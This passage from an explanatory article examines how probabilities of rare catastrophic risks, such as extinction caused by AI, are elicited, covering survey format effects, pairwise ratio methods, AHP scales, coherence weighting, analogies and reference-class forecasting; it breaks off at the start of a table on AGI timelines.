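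The online respondents' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have surveyed random people on the internet instead, with less effort.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. It showed people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

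| Event by 2100 | First median | Follow-up median | First divided by follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government might make AI its top priority if it believed the first figure, but could reasonably ignore the problem if it believed the second.

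The median for AI, however, was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. A ratio of medians does not show what any individual thought, but the public's view of AI's share of the total risk seems to have been much steadier than its view of the total risk.

### What could have moved the answers

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so the results cannot show which change affected the answers. The respondents were also answering the questions for the second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

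One explanation is that the examples lowered people's estimates. Someone with no firm opinion, shown a list that includes chances of 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million, might assume the researchers expected a number like those. The institute found some support for this in a later survey that left out the rarest examples, where several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, their answers depended on the lowest number listed.

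The other explanation is that the percentage format had raised the first answers. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections and weather forecasts, where they are rarely far below 1%. They more often hear "1 in a million" about lotteries and freak accidents. A respondent who thought extinction was possible but extremely unlikely might have written "1%" or "2%" because those seemed like the smallest ordinary answers. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

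Experiments on other subjects make it plausible that format affects people's answers. People who are less comfortable with numbers sometimes interpret "10%" and "10 out of 100" differently. But that difference is far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

Both explanations could be partly right. If percentages raise people's answers and rare examples lower them, the respondents' real beliefs may lie between 2% and 1 in 30 million, or the respondents may have had no stable belief to report. The fall does not show that the lower answers are more accurate. A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

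### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out what changed the answers, researchers could randomly assign new participants to four groups and have each participant answer only once. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the "1-in-X" format. Within each format, one group would see the ten examples and the other would see none. The percentage group that sees the examples would see them written as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%.

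The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, would predict for extinction caused by AI if the endpoints matched the institute's two surveys.

| Answer format | Examples | If only the examples matter | If only the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in X | None | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Percentage | Ten | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
| 1 in X | Ten | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

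The results would probably be less tidy. The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is about 5.8 orders of magnitude. If changing the format alone lowered the median by two orders of magnitude and adding examples alone lowered it by three, the remaining 0.8 would come from combining them. A median well above 1 in 30 million in the fourth group would suggest that asking the same people twice had contributed to the original result.

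A fifth group could use the "1-in-X" format with examples of common events only, such as rolling a particular number on a die or dying in a car accident. If it gave much higher probabilities than the group that saw rare events, people would be responding to the particular numbers listed, not just to the presence of examples.

This experiment would show why the answers changed, but not which answers were better. To test that, each group should also estimate some rare risks whose frequencies are known, and Karger suggests deaths from lightning or falling fridges. If the examples brought those estimates closer to the real frequencies, that would be a reason to use the examples for AI risk too. It would be a fairly weak reason, because extinction caused by AI, unlike death from lightning, has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

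### Would experts be affected as much?

The public survey doesn't show how far experts' estimates would move. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the follow-up method on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting online in a personal capacity, thought that both groups were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these questions and superforecasters should be more used to working with probabilities. The employee also said that the institute had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had not spent much time on this one, and that the size of the effect had surprised everyone.

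These are sensible reasons to expect a smaller effect. But another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large, since the public's answers moved by almost six orders of magnitude. If the new method lowered the experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Both groups would have moved less than the public, but the well-known gap between them would have almost disappeared.

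This is only an illustration, and some evidence suggests that people in the tournament could give very small numbers without being shown a list. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the 5th percentile of the experts' and superforecasters' answers on AI extinction at about 1 in a million, after excluding seven people, and the 95th percentile at 37%. Some participants therefore answered far below 1%, but it is unclear whether the others considered such low numbers and rejected them.

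An expert with a settled view may still have this problem. She may have read about AI risk for years and firmly believe that extinction is "unlikely but worth worrying about" without ever comparing it with a 1-in-10,000 event. She may have chosen 3% because other people in her field use numbers of that size. Researchers could easily test for this directly by asking experts for a percentage, then asking them to place the same risk among a set of reference events, and checking whether the answers match.

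### Research on very small probabilities

People tend to treat a very small probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then to treat it as much larger than it is (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). This makes tiny probabilities difficult to study, because asking about one can change the answer. In September 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute set out plans to study this problem.

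The plan was to test skilled forecasters in two ways. The first test would check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a forecaster who thinks event A is ten times as likely as B, and B ten times as likely as C, should think A is 100 times as likely as C. The second would ask for forecasts about simulated worlds, where the researchers can work out the right answer. A forecaster whose estimates were all wrong by the same factor could pass the first test and fail the second.

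The institute was also testing new ways of asking. Morris mentions one from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities such as brightness or weight. Participants would see a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and say whether their own estimate was higher or lower. This is much like the bracketing procedure above, but it uses a natural event instead of a code. In a comment on the plan, Stan Pinsent suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, then narrowing it down, which wouldn't require people to know how common lightning strikes are.

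The results could affect policy. Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophic risk of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%. Pinsent objected that people are probably much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about events that rare. If he is right, forecasts of tiny risks already tend to be too high, and the extra caution would add to the error. He offered this view as a hunch and suggested that researchers make it a priority to find out which direction the errors run.

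By the 2024 interview, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on low and medium probabilities. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. But the team had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the finding would last. The full results don't seem to be easily available as of October 2026, so analysts still have little evidence about which method to use.

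Karger demonstrated one method in the interview. He asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergic reactions were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the real figure was around 1 in 50,000, so her underestimate had shrunk from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of about 1.4.

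The comparison raised her estimate, so a rare reference event does not always lower people's estimates. The comparison helped because she knew something about how both kinds of death happen. Karger warned that one good result doesn't show that the method works on average, and his team was still investigating whether reference events improve forecasts or just anchor people to the wrong number.

Karger proposes moving gradually from bee stings to extinction by AI, using questions whose base rate is useful but imperfect. One example is the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. Today's death rate is a good starting point, but the forecaster also has to consider how technology might change it. If reference events still improved forecasts on such questions, there would be more reason to trust them for risks with no base rate.

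## Deriving probabilities from "how many times more likely"

An expert can also compare uncertain outcomes with each other, without any reference event. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, answers such as "four times as likely" are enough to calculate a probability for each. Por and Budescu (2017) tested such a method in *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons*. A judge looks at two outcomes at a time and says which is more likely and by how much. The analyst calculates the probabilities from these answers, so the judge never has to state one.

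### Turning ratios into probabilities

Suppose an expert compares three possible outcomes for the most damaging AI-enabled cyberattack of next year. Outcome A is less than $1 billion in damage, or no such attack. Outcome B is $1 billion to $10 billion in damage, and outcome C is more than $10 billion. She says that A is 4 times as likely as B, that B is 3 times as likely as C, and that A is 6 times as likely as C.

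The analyst enters these three answers above the diagonal of a matrix and their reciprocals below it, so that each row shows how many times as likely one outcome is as each of the others. The analyst then takes the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For A this is ∛(1 × 4 × 6), or about 2.88. To get the probabilities, the analyst divides each geometric mean by the sum of all three, about 4.17.

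| | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.88 | 0.69 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The expert has contradicted herself. If A is 4 times as likely as B, and B is 3 times as likely as C, then A should be 12 times as likely as C, but she said 6. The method spreads this factor-of-2 discrepancy evenly over her three answers, changing each by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Before rounding, the probabilities in the table make A about 3.2 times as likely as B, B about 2.4 times as likely as C, and A about 7.6 times as likely as C.

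The geometric means are a least-squares solution on a logarithmic scale, as Budescu, Crouch and Morera explain in *A Multi-Criteria Comparison of Response Scales and Scaling Methods in the AHP* (1996). If rᵢⱼ is the expert's ratio for outcomes i and j, they are the weights w that minimize the sum of (ln rᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ))². Doubling a ratio and halving it therefore count as equally large errors.

Any two of her answers are enough to calculate the probabilities. The first two put C at 6%, the last two put it at 10%, and the first and third put it at 12%. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) treats such conflicts as a sign that someone holds several reasonable views at once. Its method uses random sampling to estimate the probability that one option really ranks above another. A reader of the cyberattack estimate would learn more from "6% to 12%" than from "9%". But the expert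 may have misjudged one ratio, so the analyst should ask her about the conflict before reporting a range.

### Are the results more accurate?

Por and Budescu compared the ratio method with direct estimates in two studies. In the first, people judged the probabilities of combinations of events, such as a sunny day and a rise in the stock market, both directly and by comparing the combinations in pairs. In the second, people learnt how often pairs of invented events occurred and then gave both kinds of estimate. The estimates from ratios were significantly more accurate in both studies, meaning that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may be small.

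Han-Hui Por's 2013 dissertation, *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, gives more detail. It describes four studies, the last two of which derived probabilities from ratios. These two are probably the experiments published later, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Direct estimates were generally the least accurate and least consistent of the methods compared. In the fourth study, more people chose to review their direct estimates than their pairwise ones, but the extra attention didn't make the direct estimates more accurate.

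Por also found that pairwise judgments were more accurate than direct ones for people with low numeracy. Most AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, so they may benefit less. The examples also differ from AI risk, because sunny days and market rises are common and people have seen many of them. An expert who thinks extinction has a probability of 0.3% would have to judge survival about 332 times as likely, and results for everyday events give little reason to trust a ratio of that size.

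One plausible reason comparisons might be steadier than percentages is that small random changes in a person's opinion often leave a comparison unaffected, as *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* suggests. Someone who thinks C is about three times as likely as D will still say "more than twice as likely" if her opinion shifts slightly. But any shift makes "equally likely" false, and the same is true of "exactly three times as likely", which is the sort of answer the ratio method needs. This explanation is therefore a stronger reason to ask which outcome is more likely than to ask how much more likely it is.

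*What I Disbelieve* (2026) compares stated probabilities with a ranking method that asks for neither probabilities nor ratios. Participants estimated the probabilities of three outcomes and also ranked the outcomes by how strongly they disbelieved each one, or how much it would surprise them. In the two conditions, 56% and 58% of the ranks agreed with the objective probabilities, compared with 31% and 34% of the stated probabilities. Ranks are coarser than percentages and so easier to match, which could explain some of the gap, but people may also know more about relative likelihood than their percentages show.

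### Continuous quantities

An uncertain quantity, such as the total damage from computer worms next year, has no natural list of outcomes, so the analyst has to divide it into ranges. The choice of ranges can change the answers because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see.

Fan (2019), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, applied the ratio method to this problem. Judges compared every pair of ranges and said how many times more likely one was than the other. Fan used a simulation to find good ways of dividing a quantity into ranges, then ran two experiments that compared ratio judgments with direct estimates for several divisions. The ratio judgments gave more accurate probabilities and depended less on the choice of ranges. Participants also rated the procedure favourably.

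The method takes more questions, because comparing every pair of n outcomes requires n(n − 1)/2 answers. Six ranges need 15 and ten need 45. Fan's method also assumes the quantity has a lower and an upper limit. Worm damage has no obvious upper limit, so the analyst would have to choose one or make the last range open-ended. A date before 2100 is easier to handle, as long as the outcomes include the event not happening by then.

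### Giving more weight to coherent judges

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. If an expert gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, those probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 110%. Subtracting five percentage points from each gives 65% and 35%, the closest pair that adds up to 100%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* calls this kind of correction coherentization. An analyst can also give more weight to experts whose original answers were more coherent.

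The experiment in that paper used both direct and ratio judgments, for real forecasts and for events with known distributions. Coherentization improved accuracy in every comparison. More coherent judges also tended to be more accurate, so weighting them more heavily could also help. The size of that benefit depended on how the researchers asked the questions and calculated the weights. Weighting helped most on the questions used to calculate the weights, and less on unrelated ones. Judges were about equally overconfident in their direct and ratio judgments, so asking for ratios does not seem to reduce overconfidence.

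Coherence weighting is attractive for AI risk because it needs only a few logically related answers from each expert, while a record of accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100 would take decades to collect. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the expert in the first example had said 4, 3 and 12, her answers would have been consistent, but her 6% for the worst outcome could still have been far too high or too low.

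Researchers have worked on the idea for more than a decade. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* used several related forecasts from each person to decide how much weight that person should receive. *The wisdom of the coherent* (2024) notes that much about the approach remains unclear, including practical questions. The approach also lacked a good general test of coherence, so Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. Researchers studying AI risk could give their experts this questionnaire before the main survey.

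### When the outcomes leave something out

The calculation gives probabilities only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Suppose A, B and C were instead a destructive worm, the theft of an AI model and an attack on a power company. All three could happen next year, or none, so 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09 would be only their relative likelihoods.

Some studies need only relative weights, not absolute probabilities. For *Introduction of African Swine Fever into the European Union*, 24 scientists helped assess how the virus might arrive in illegally imported pork. The study used pairwise comparisons to weight the risk indicators. According to the study, such comparisons also let researchers check each expert's consistency.

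To get absolute probabilities, the analyst needs to know at least one of them. If the known event has probability p₀ and weight w₀, an event with weight w has probability p₀ × w/w₀. For example, if the attack on the power company has a 1% chance, the theft has a 2.4% chance and the worm 7.6%. Any error in the known probability changes the other estimates by the same factor, so if the correct figure is 0.1%, all three estimates are ten times too high.

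The formula can also give probabilities above 100%. If the attack on the power company had a 20% chance, the worm would have a 151% chance. Applying the ratios to odds avoids this, but is valid only if the expert meant odds when she gave the ratios.

### Anchored comparisons in risk analysis

Spacecraft engineers have used this approach to estimate the risk that a vehicle explodes during a controlled re-entry. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (De Persis, Bosque and colleagues, 2019) starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause the accident. Each expert picks the failure whose probability she is most confident about, called the cornerstone, and gives a range for that probability. She then says whether each of the other failures is as probable as the cornerstone, or moderately, strongly, very strongly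 or absolutely more or less probable. Ideally, she also compares the other failures with each other.

De Persis and colleagues convert these labels to scores, use geometric means to turn the scores into weights, and scale the cornerstone's range up or down by those weights. In their worked example, the cornerstone has a range of 1% to 5% and an expected probability of 2.0%. A failure that the expert called very strongly more probable gets 6.8%, about 3.4 times the cornerstone's probability. Combining all four failures in the fault tree gives an 8.8% chance of the accident.

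The scores themselves are questionable. "Moderately more probable" scores 1.04 and "moderately less probable" scores 0.53, although true ratios would be reciprocals of each other. De Persis and colleagues chose the scores to produce suitable results when the cornerstone has an average probability of 50%, which is far from the 2% in this example. As a result, when the expert calls one failure moderately less probable than the cornerstone, a calculation using only comparisons with the cornerstone puts that failure at 2.3%, which is slightly *more* probable. Using the full set of comparisons corrects the order and puts it at 1.5%. Asking the expert for a number instead of a label would avoid the problem.

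Human reliability analysts, who study mistakes by people such as control-room operators, have also anchored paired comparisons to known error rates. In one version, experts say only which of two mistakes is more likely. The more often they pick one over the other, the further apart the analyst places the two on a scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst needs two known error rates to turn scores into probabilities.

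Suppose operators make one kind of mistake on 1 in 100 occasions and another on 1 in 10,000, and the comparisons give these mistakes scores of 8 and 2. A difference of six points then corresponds to a factor of 100 in probability. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the probability, a third mistake with a score of 5 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The analyst could test this assumption with a third known error rate. An AI risk study could use this method only if it had at least two comparable events with well-established probabilities.

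An analyst with several reference events can combine the estimates they imply. Suppose an expert calls an AI incident four times as likely as an event with a 1% chance and half as likely as one with a 10% chance. These answers imply probabilities of 4% and 5%, and their geometric mean is about 4.5%. Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026), in *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, show how to do this for any number of items. They treat each ratio as a noisy measurement and estimate the unknown weights (here, probabilities) by linear regression on the logarithms. Comparisons must link every item to a reference event, either directly or through other items.

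The regression also estimates how likely the items are to be in the right order. Kułakowski and colleagues point out that even very inconsistent answers can reliably order two items of very different sizes, while fairly consistent answers may not reliably order two similar ones. They suggest reporting a tie when the order is too uncertain. But the regression cannot detect an error that is the same for every AI risk.

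### Saaty's scale and its critics

De Persis and colleagues use labels that follow the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare options or criteria in pairs, and the method turns their answers into priorities. Saaty's original labels were equal (1), weak (3), essential or strong (5), demonstrated (7) and absolute (9), with the even numbers for judgments in between. Researchers soon applied the method to subjective probabilities also.

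The scale makes it hard to be consistent. If an expert thinks A is 5 times as likely as B, and B is 5 times as likely as C, she should say that A is 25 times as likely as C, but the scale stops at 9. Budescu and colleagues counted 969 possible sets of three values on the scale and found that only 45 of them, or 4.6%, were consistent. An inconsistent matrix may therefore result from the scale rather than from the expert's judgment.

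The numbers attached to the labels are also largely arbitrary. Others have proposed taking their square roots, or replacing them with numbers that grow by a constant factor, as Lootsma did. The table shows how the choice of scale changes the probability of the less likely outcome when there are only two.

| Saaty's label for the more likely outcome | Saaty (up to 9) | Square roots (up to 3) | Lootsma (up to 16) | Lootsma (up to 256) |
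|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% | 37% | 33% | 20% |
| Strong | 17% | 31% | 20% | 6% |
| Demonstrated | 13% | 27% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Absolute | 10% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

An expert who chose "absolute" could have meant anything from 0.4% to 25%, depending on the scale. On Saaty's own scale, the less likely of two outcomes always has a probability of at least 10%, so the scale cannot express most published estimates of extinction from AI. The fitted phrases for "much more probable" described earlier had a similar problem with small risks.

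Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, extends the scale beyond 9 by grouping items of similar size into clusters. For example, a chain of comparisons of 9, 9 and 4 gives a ratio of 324, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%. The expert would need suitable events to compare at each step, and errors could compound. If each of the three ratios were 50% too high, the final ratio would be 3.4 times the correct value.

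Budescu and colleagues compared seven scales using 29 psychology students' judgments of five imaginary apartments. Scales with more widely spaced numbers separated the apartments more clearly but fitted the answers less well. The fit is weak evidence about which scale is right, though, because squaring every ratio doubles the logarithm of every error, which quadruples the squared errors, and taking square roots makes them a quarter as large. The results match this almost exactly, with an average misfit of 1.72 for Saaty's scale, 6.89 for its squares and 0.43 for its square roots. Choosing between scales for probabilities would require events whose probabilities the researchers know, as in Por and Budescu's second study.

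Critics have also objected to Saaty's use of the matrix's main eigenvector, a set of weights that multiplication by the matrix changes only in overall size. With three outcomes, it gives the same result as the geometric mean, so it would not have changed the cyberattack example. With four or more, the two can differ if the answers are inconsistent. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* reports a problem with the eigenvector method that Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out in 1979. Asking how many times *less* likely each outcome is, and then inverting the result, can give different weights from asking how many times *more* likely it is. The geometric mean always gives the same weights both ways.

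The same report describes a simulation in which Williams and Crawford added random errors to known ratios among 5, 7 or 10 items. The geometric mean came closer to the true values than the eigenvector method in 58% of cases with one type of error and 62% with another. The two methods were about equally accurate when the errors were small. With the largest errors and ten items, the geometric mean was closer 71% of the time for the first type and 92% for the second. Budescu and colleagues note that the methods usually agree well in practice, so an analyst should probably worry more about the scale than about which method to use.

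Saaty also measures inconsistency, with an index that is zero when all the answers are consistent with one another, and at first recommended accepting values up to 0.1. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* shows through simulations that this test is weaker with few items. Slightly more than 5% of matrices filled with random answers would pass with four items, compared with fewer than 1% with six. The expert in the cyberattack example would pass easily, with an index of about 0.03, even though one of her ratios was half what the other two implied.

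### Comparing the value of research

Researchers in effective altruism have used ratio judgments to estimate the value of research. Nuño Sempere asked six of them to compare 15 pieces of work, including a short wiki entry, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) reanalysed their answers with a regression much like that of Kułakowski and colleagues. One paper had a fixed value of 1, which set the scale for the rest.

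Moss measured each judge's inconsistency as the typical gap between their answers and the values that best fitted all their comparisons. For five of the six judges, this gap was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Gavin Leech it was about 9, but removing four of his 36 answers reduced it to 2.4. Removing the worst-fitting answers will usually make a judge look more consistent, so Moss recommends a type of regression that gives extreme answers less influence.

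The estimates were very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the value Leech placed on Shannon's work ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference paper. Combining all six judges' estimates gave a narrower interval of 44 to 10,740, which still spans more than two orders of magnitude. Moss suspects that some judges considered how soon someone else would have invented information theory and others didn't. If so, they were answering different questions, and more comparisons would not resolve the disagreement.

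Agreement between the judges was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Moss found impressive. For pairs of judges, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. But the measure uses logarithms, and Leech's estimates for the most and least valuable items differed by a factor of roughly 500 million. With a range that wide, judges can agree well overall and still differ by a factor of ten or more on a particular item.

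Moss advises judges not to try to be consistent, because remembering earlier answers makes later ones less independent. In another exercise, which applied pairwise comparisons to AI risk, judges gave a probability distribution for each ratio instead of a single number. An analyst could then give more weight to the comparisons that judges were more certain about. Moss doubts that collecting distributions is worth the effort, because conflicts between a judge's single-number ratios already show how uncertain the judge is.

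Even perfectly consistent answers of this kind would measure relative value, not probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has the same expected value as one that is certain to save 100, although their chances of success differ by a factor of 100. If an expert says that one AI safety project is ten times as valuable as another, she may think it is more likely to succeed, that it would do more good if it did, or both. Dividing a project's value by the total gives its share of the value, but doesn't show how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe.

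## Estimating from analogous cases

An expert who can't give a ratio may still know of a similar past case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things. An analogy prompts people to apply conclusions from the familiar case to the new one.

Ketokivi, Mantere and Cornelissen (2017), who study theories of organisations, distinguish analogies that only express an idea from analogies that form part of an argument and need the same scrutiny as any other reasoning. "AI is like nuclear weapons" usually only expresses the idea that the technology is powerful and that governments compete for it, and no numerical estimate follows from that.

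To get a number from an analogy, an analyst needs a source case, a stated similarity, a known outcome and a rule for transferring that outcome. The source case could be the spread of nuclear weapons, and the similarity could be that rival states want both technologies and that the first version of each is expensive to build. The known outcome is that nine countries have nuclear weapons about 80 years after the first test. If the rule is to assume the same rate of spread, the estimate is that roughly one new country will acquire the most dangerous AI systems every decade. Stating each part gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb but could copy a stolen AI model in hours, so the rate of nuclear spread may not apply to AI.

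### Structured analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure called structured analogies. *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2018) recommends a version in which about ten experts read a description of the target situation. Each expert lists similar past situations, rates how similar they are, and matches their outcomes to the possible outcomes of the target. An administrator then takes the outcome implied by each expert's highest-rated analogy and uses the most common of these outcomes as the forecast.

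Suppose ten experts consider how a government will respond to a serious AI accident. It could do nothing, suspend the product or pass a new law. Five experts' best analogies, such as the grounding of an aircraft type after a crash, suggest a suspension. Three suggest a new law and two suggest no action, so the administrator forecasts a suspension. Because the administrator makes the forecast, the experts cannot list their cases and then ignore them.

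The forecast is an outcome without a probability attached. Green and Armstrong's experiment only checked whether forecasts were right or wrong, so it doesn't show that the share of experts who predict an outcome is a well-calibrated estimate of its probability, such as 50% when five out of ten predict it.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the procedure on decisions in eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a military standoff over water.

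| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The figure for guessing comes from INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a news release about a related paper on eight conflicts.

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis (2003), apparently describes the same experiment, with almost identical percentages. There, 41 experts working alone made 60 forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without. If all those forecasts were independent, the 14-point difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the real benefit could be anywhere from nothing to about 30 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the same people forecast several conflicts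 and there were only eight conflicts.

In the thesis, role-play was more accurate than structured analogies. Students who acted out the conflicts predicted 62% of the decisions correctly. Role-play might help predict how a government would respond to an AI accident, but it is less clear how it could help estimate the probability of one.

The 60% result suggests that first-hand knowledge of a similar case helps forecasters more than general expertise does. In Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts using unaided judgment did little better than novices, and the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the rest. But the comparison behind the 60% result was not randomized. The experts who could recall two analogies may have been better forecasters anyway, or may have worked on easier conflicts. AI risk researchers would also struggle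 to find such people, since hardly anyone has direct experience of something close to an AI catastrophe.

### Later tests

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to predict the results of two government programmes in an EU country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgment and another twenty used analogies. Using analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% on average, much less than in the conflict experiment. The experts recalled only about one analogy per programme, and those who recalled two or three seemed to do better.

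Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to choose which of five ranges contained the share of objectives it would achieve. Unaided judgment was right 22.64% of the time (12 of 53 answers) and judgment using analogies 27.27% (12 of 44), while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The number of correct answers was the same, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from having fewer answers in the second session. The students had also already answered the question once without analogies. Groups that discussed their analogies did much better, at 57%, but there were only eight groups.

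In both studies the participants made the final forecasts themselves, so neither tested the administrator's rule.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2012 study by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, which Armstrong and Green describe. For 19 unreleased films, raters chose similar films from a database and scored their similarity. Their forecasts of box office revenue, adjusted for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel, had less than half the error of regression models. But films are an easy case because there are thousands of them and studios know how much each one earned.

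Armstrong and Green report that structured analogies reduced errors by about 40% on average across ten tests. Eight of the ten are apparently the original conflicts. In the 2007 paper, the share of wrong forecasts in those conflicts fell from 68% to 54%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

### One event, many reference classes

In reference-class forecasting, an analyst chooses many similar past cases instead of the single closest match, finds how often the outcome occurred among them, and uses that frequency as a starting probability. She then adjusts it for anything unusual about the new case. To forecast a quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, she looks at the whole range of costs across the past cases.

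Estimating from analogous cases is difficult because every case belongs to many classes. A 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates. A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer members, and a complete description fits only one person. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

The choice can matter a lot, as in Halstead and Righetti's scenario where AI enables many more hackers to write the exploits for a $10 billion worm. In about 16 years of records, only NotPetya came near $10 billion in damage, and it struck in 2017, a few months after the National Security Agency leak.

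An analyst could compare the scenario with ordinary years or with years in which powerful exploits leaked. If 2017 is the only leak year, each class has very few relevant events, so a raw frequency would give 0% or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by estimating that an event that happened in s of n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next trial.

| Reference class | Years | Years with a $10 billion worm | Estimate |
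|---|---|---|---|
| Years without a major leak of exploits | 15 | 0 | 1/17, or 6% |
| Years with a major leak | 1 | 1 | 2/3, or 67% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 11, and both classes are defensible. AI in this scenario would give many more people powerful exploits, roughly as the leak did. But the US and UK governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, so the leak is weak evidence about what lone hackers would do. The 67% is especially fragile, because it comes from a single year and depends heavily on Laplace's rule.

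The survey's medians for this scenario, 41% for the experts and 15% for the superforecasters, fall between the two estimates. Putting a weight of 58% on leak years and the rest on ordinary years would give the experts' figure, while a 15% weight on leak years would give the superforecasters'. The respondents may have reasoned quite differently, but a disagreement about which past years are relevant would be enough to explain the gap between the groups.

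### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), published at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses other fields of research as a reference class for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task. Many fields of science and engineering aim at highly ambitious technologies, and their record suggests how likely such a field is to reach its goal in any one year.

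Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the semi-informative priors model treats the development of AGI as a series of trials with an unknown probability of success. Each failure lowers the estimate of that probability. Laplace's rule works the same way but starts from 1/2, so it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. Analogous fields provide a more sensible starting point.

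In a simple version of the model, let f be the chance of success in the first year and n the number of years that have passed without success. The probability of success within the next m years is then

m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

Suppose AI research began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036.

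| Chance of success in the first year | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
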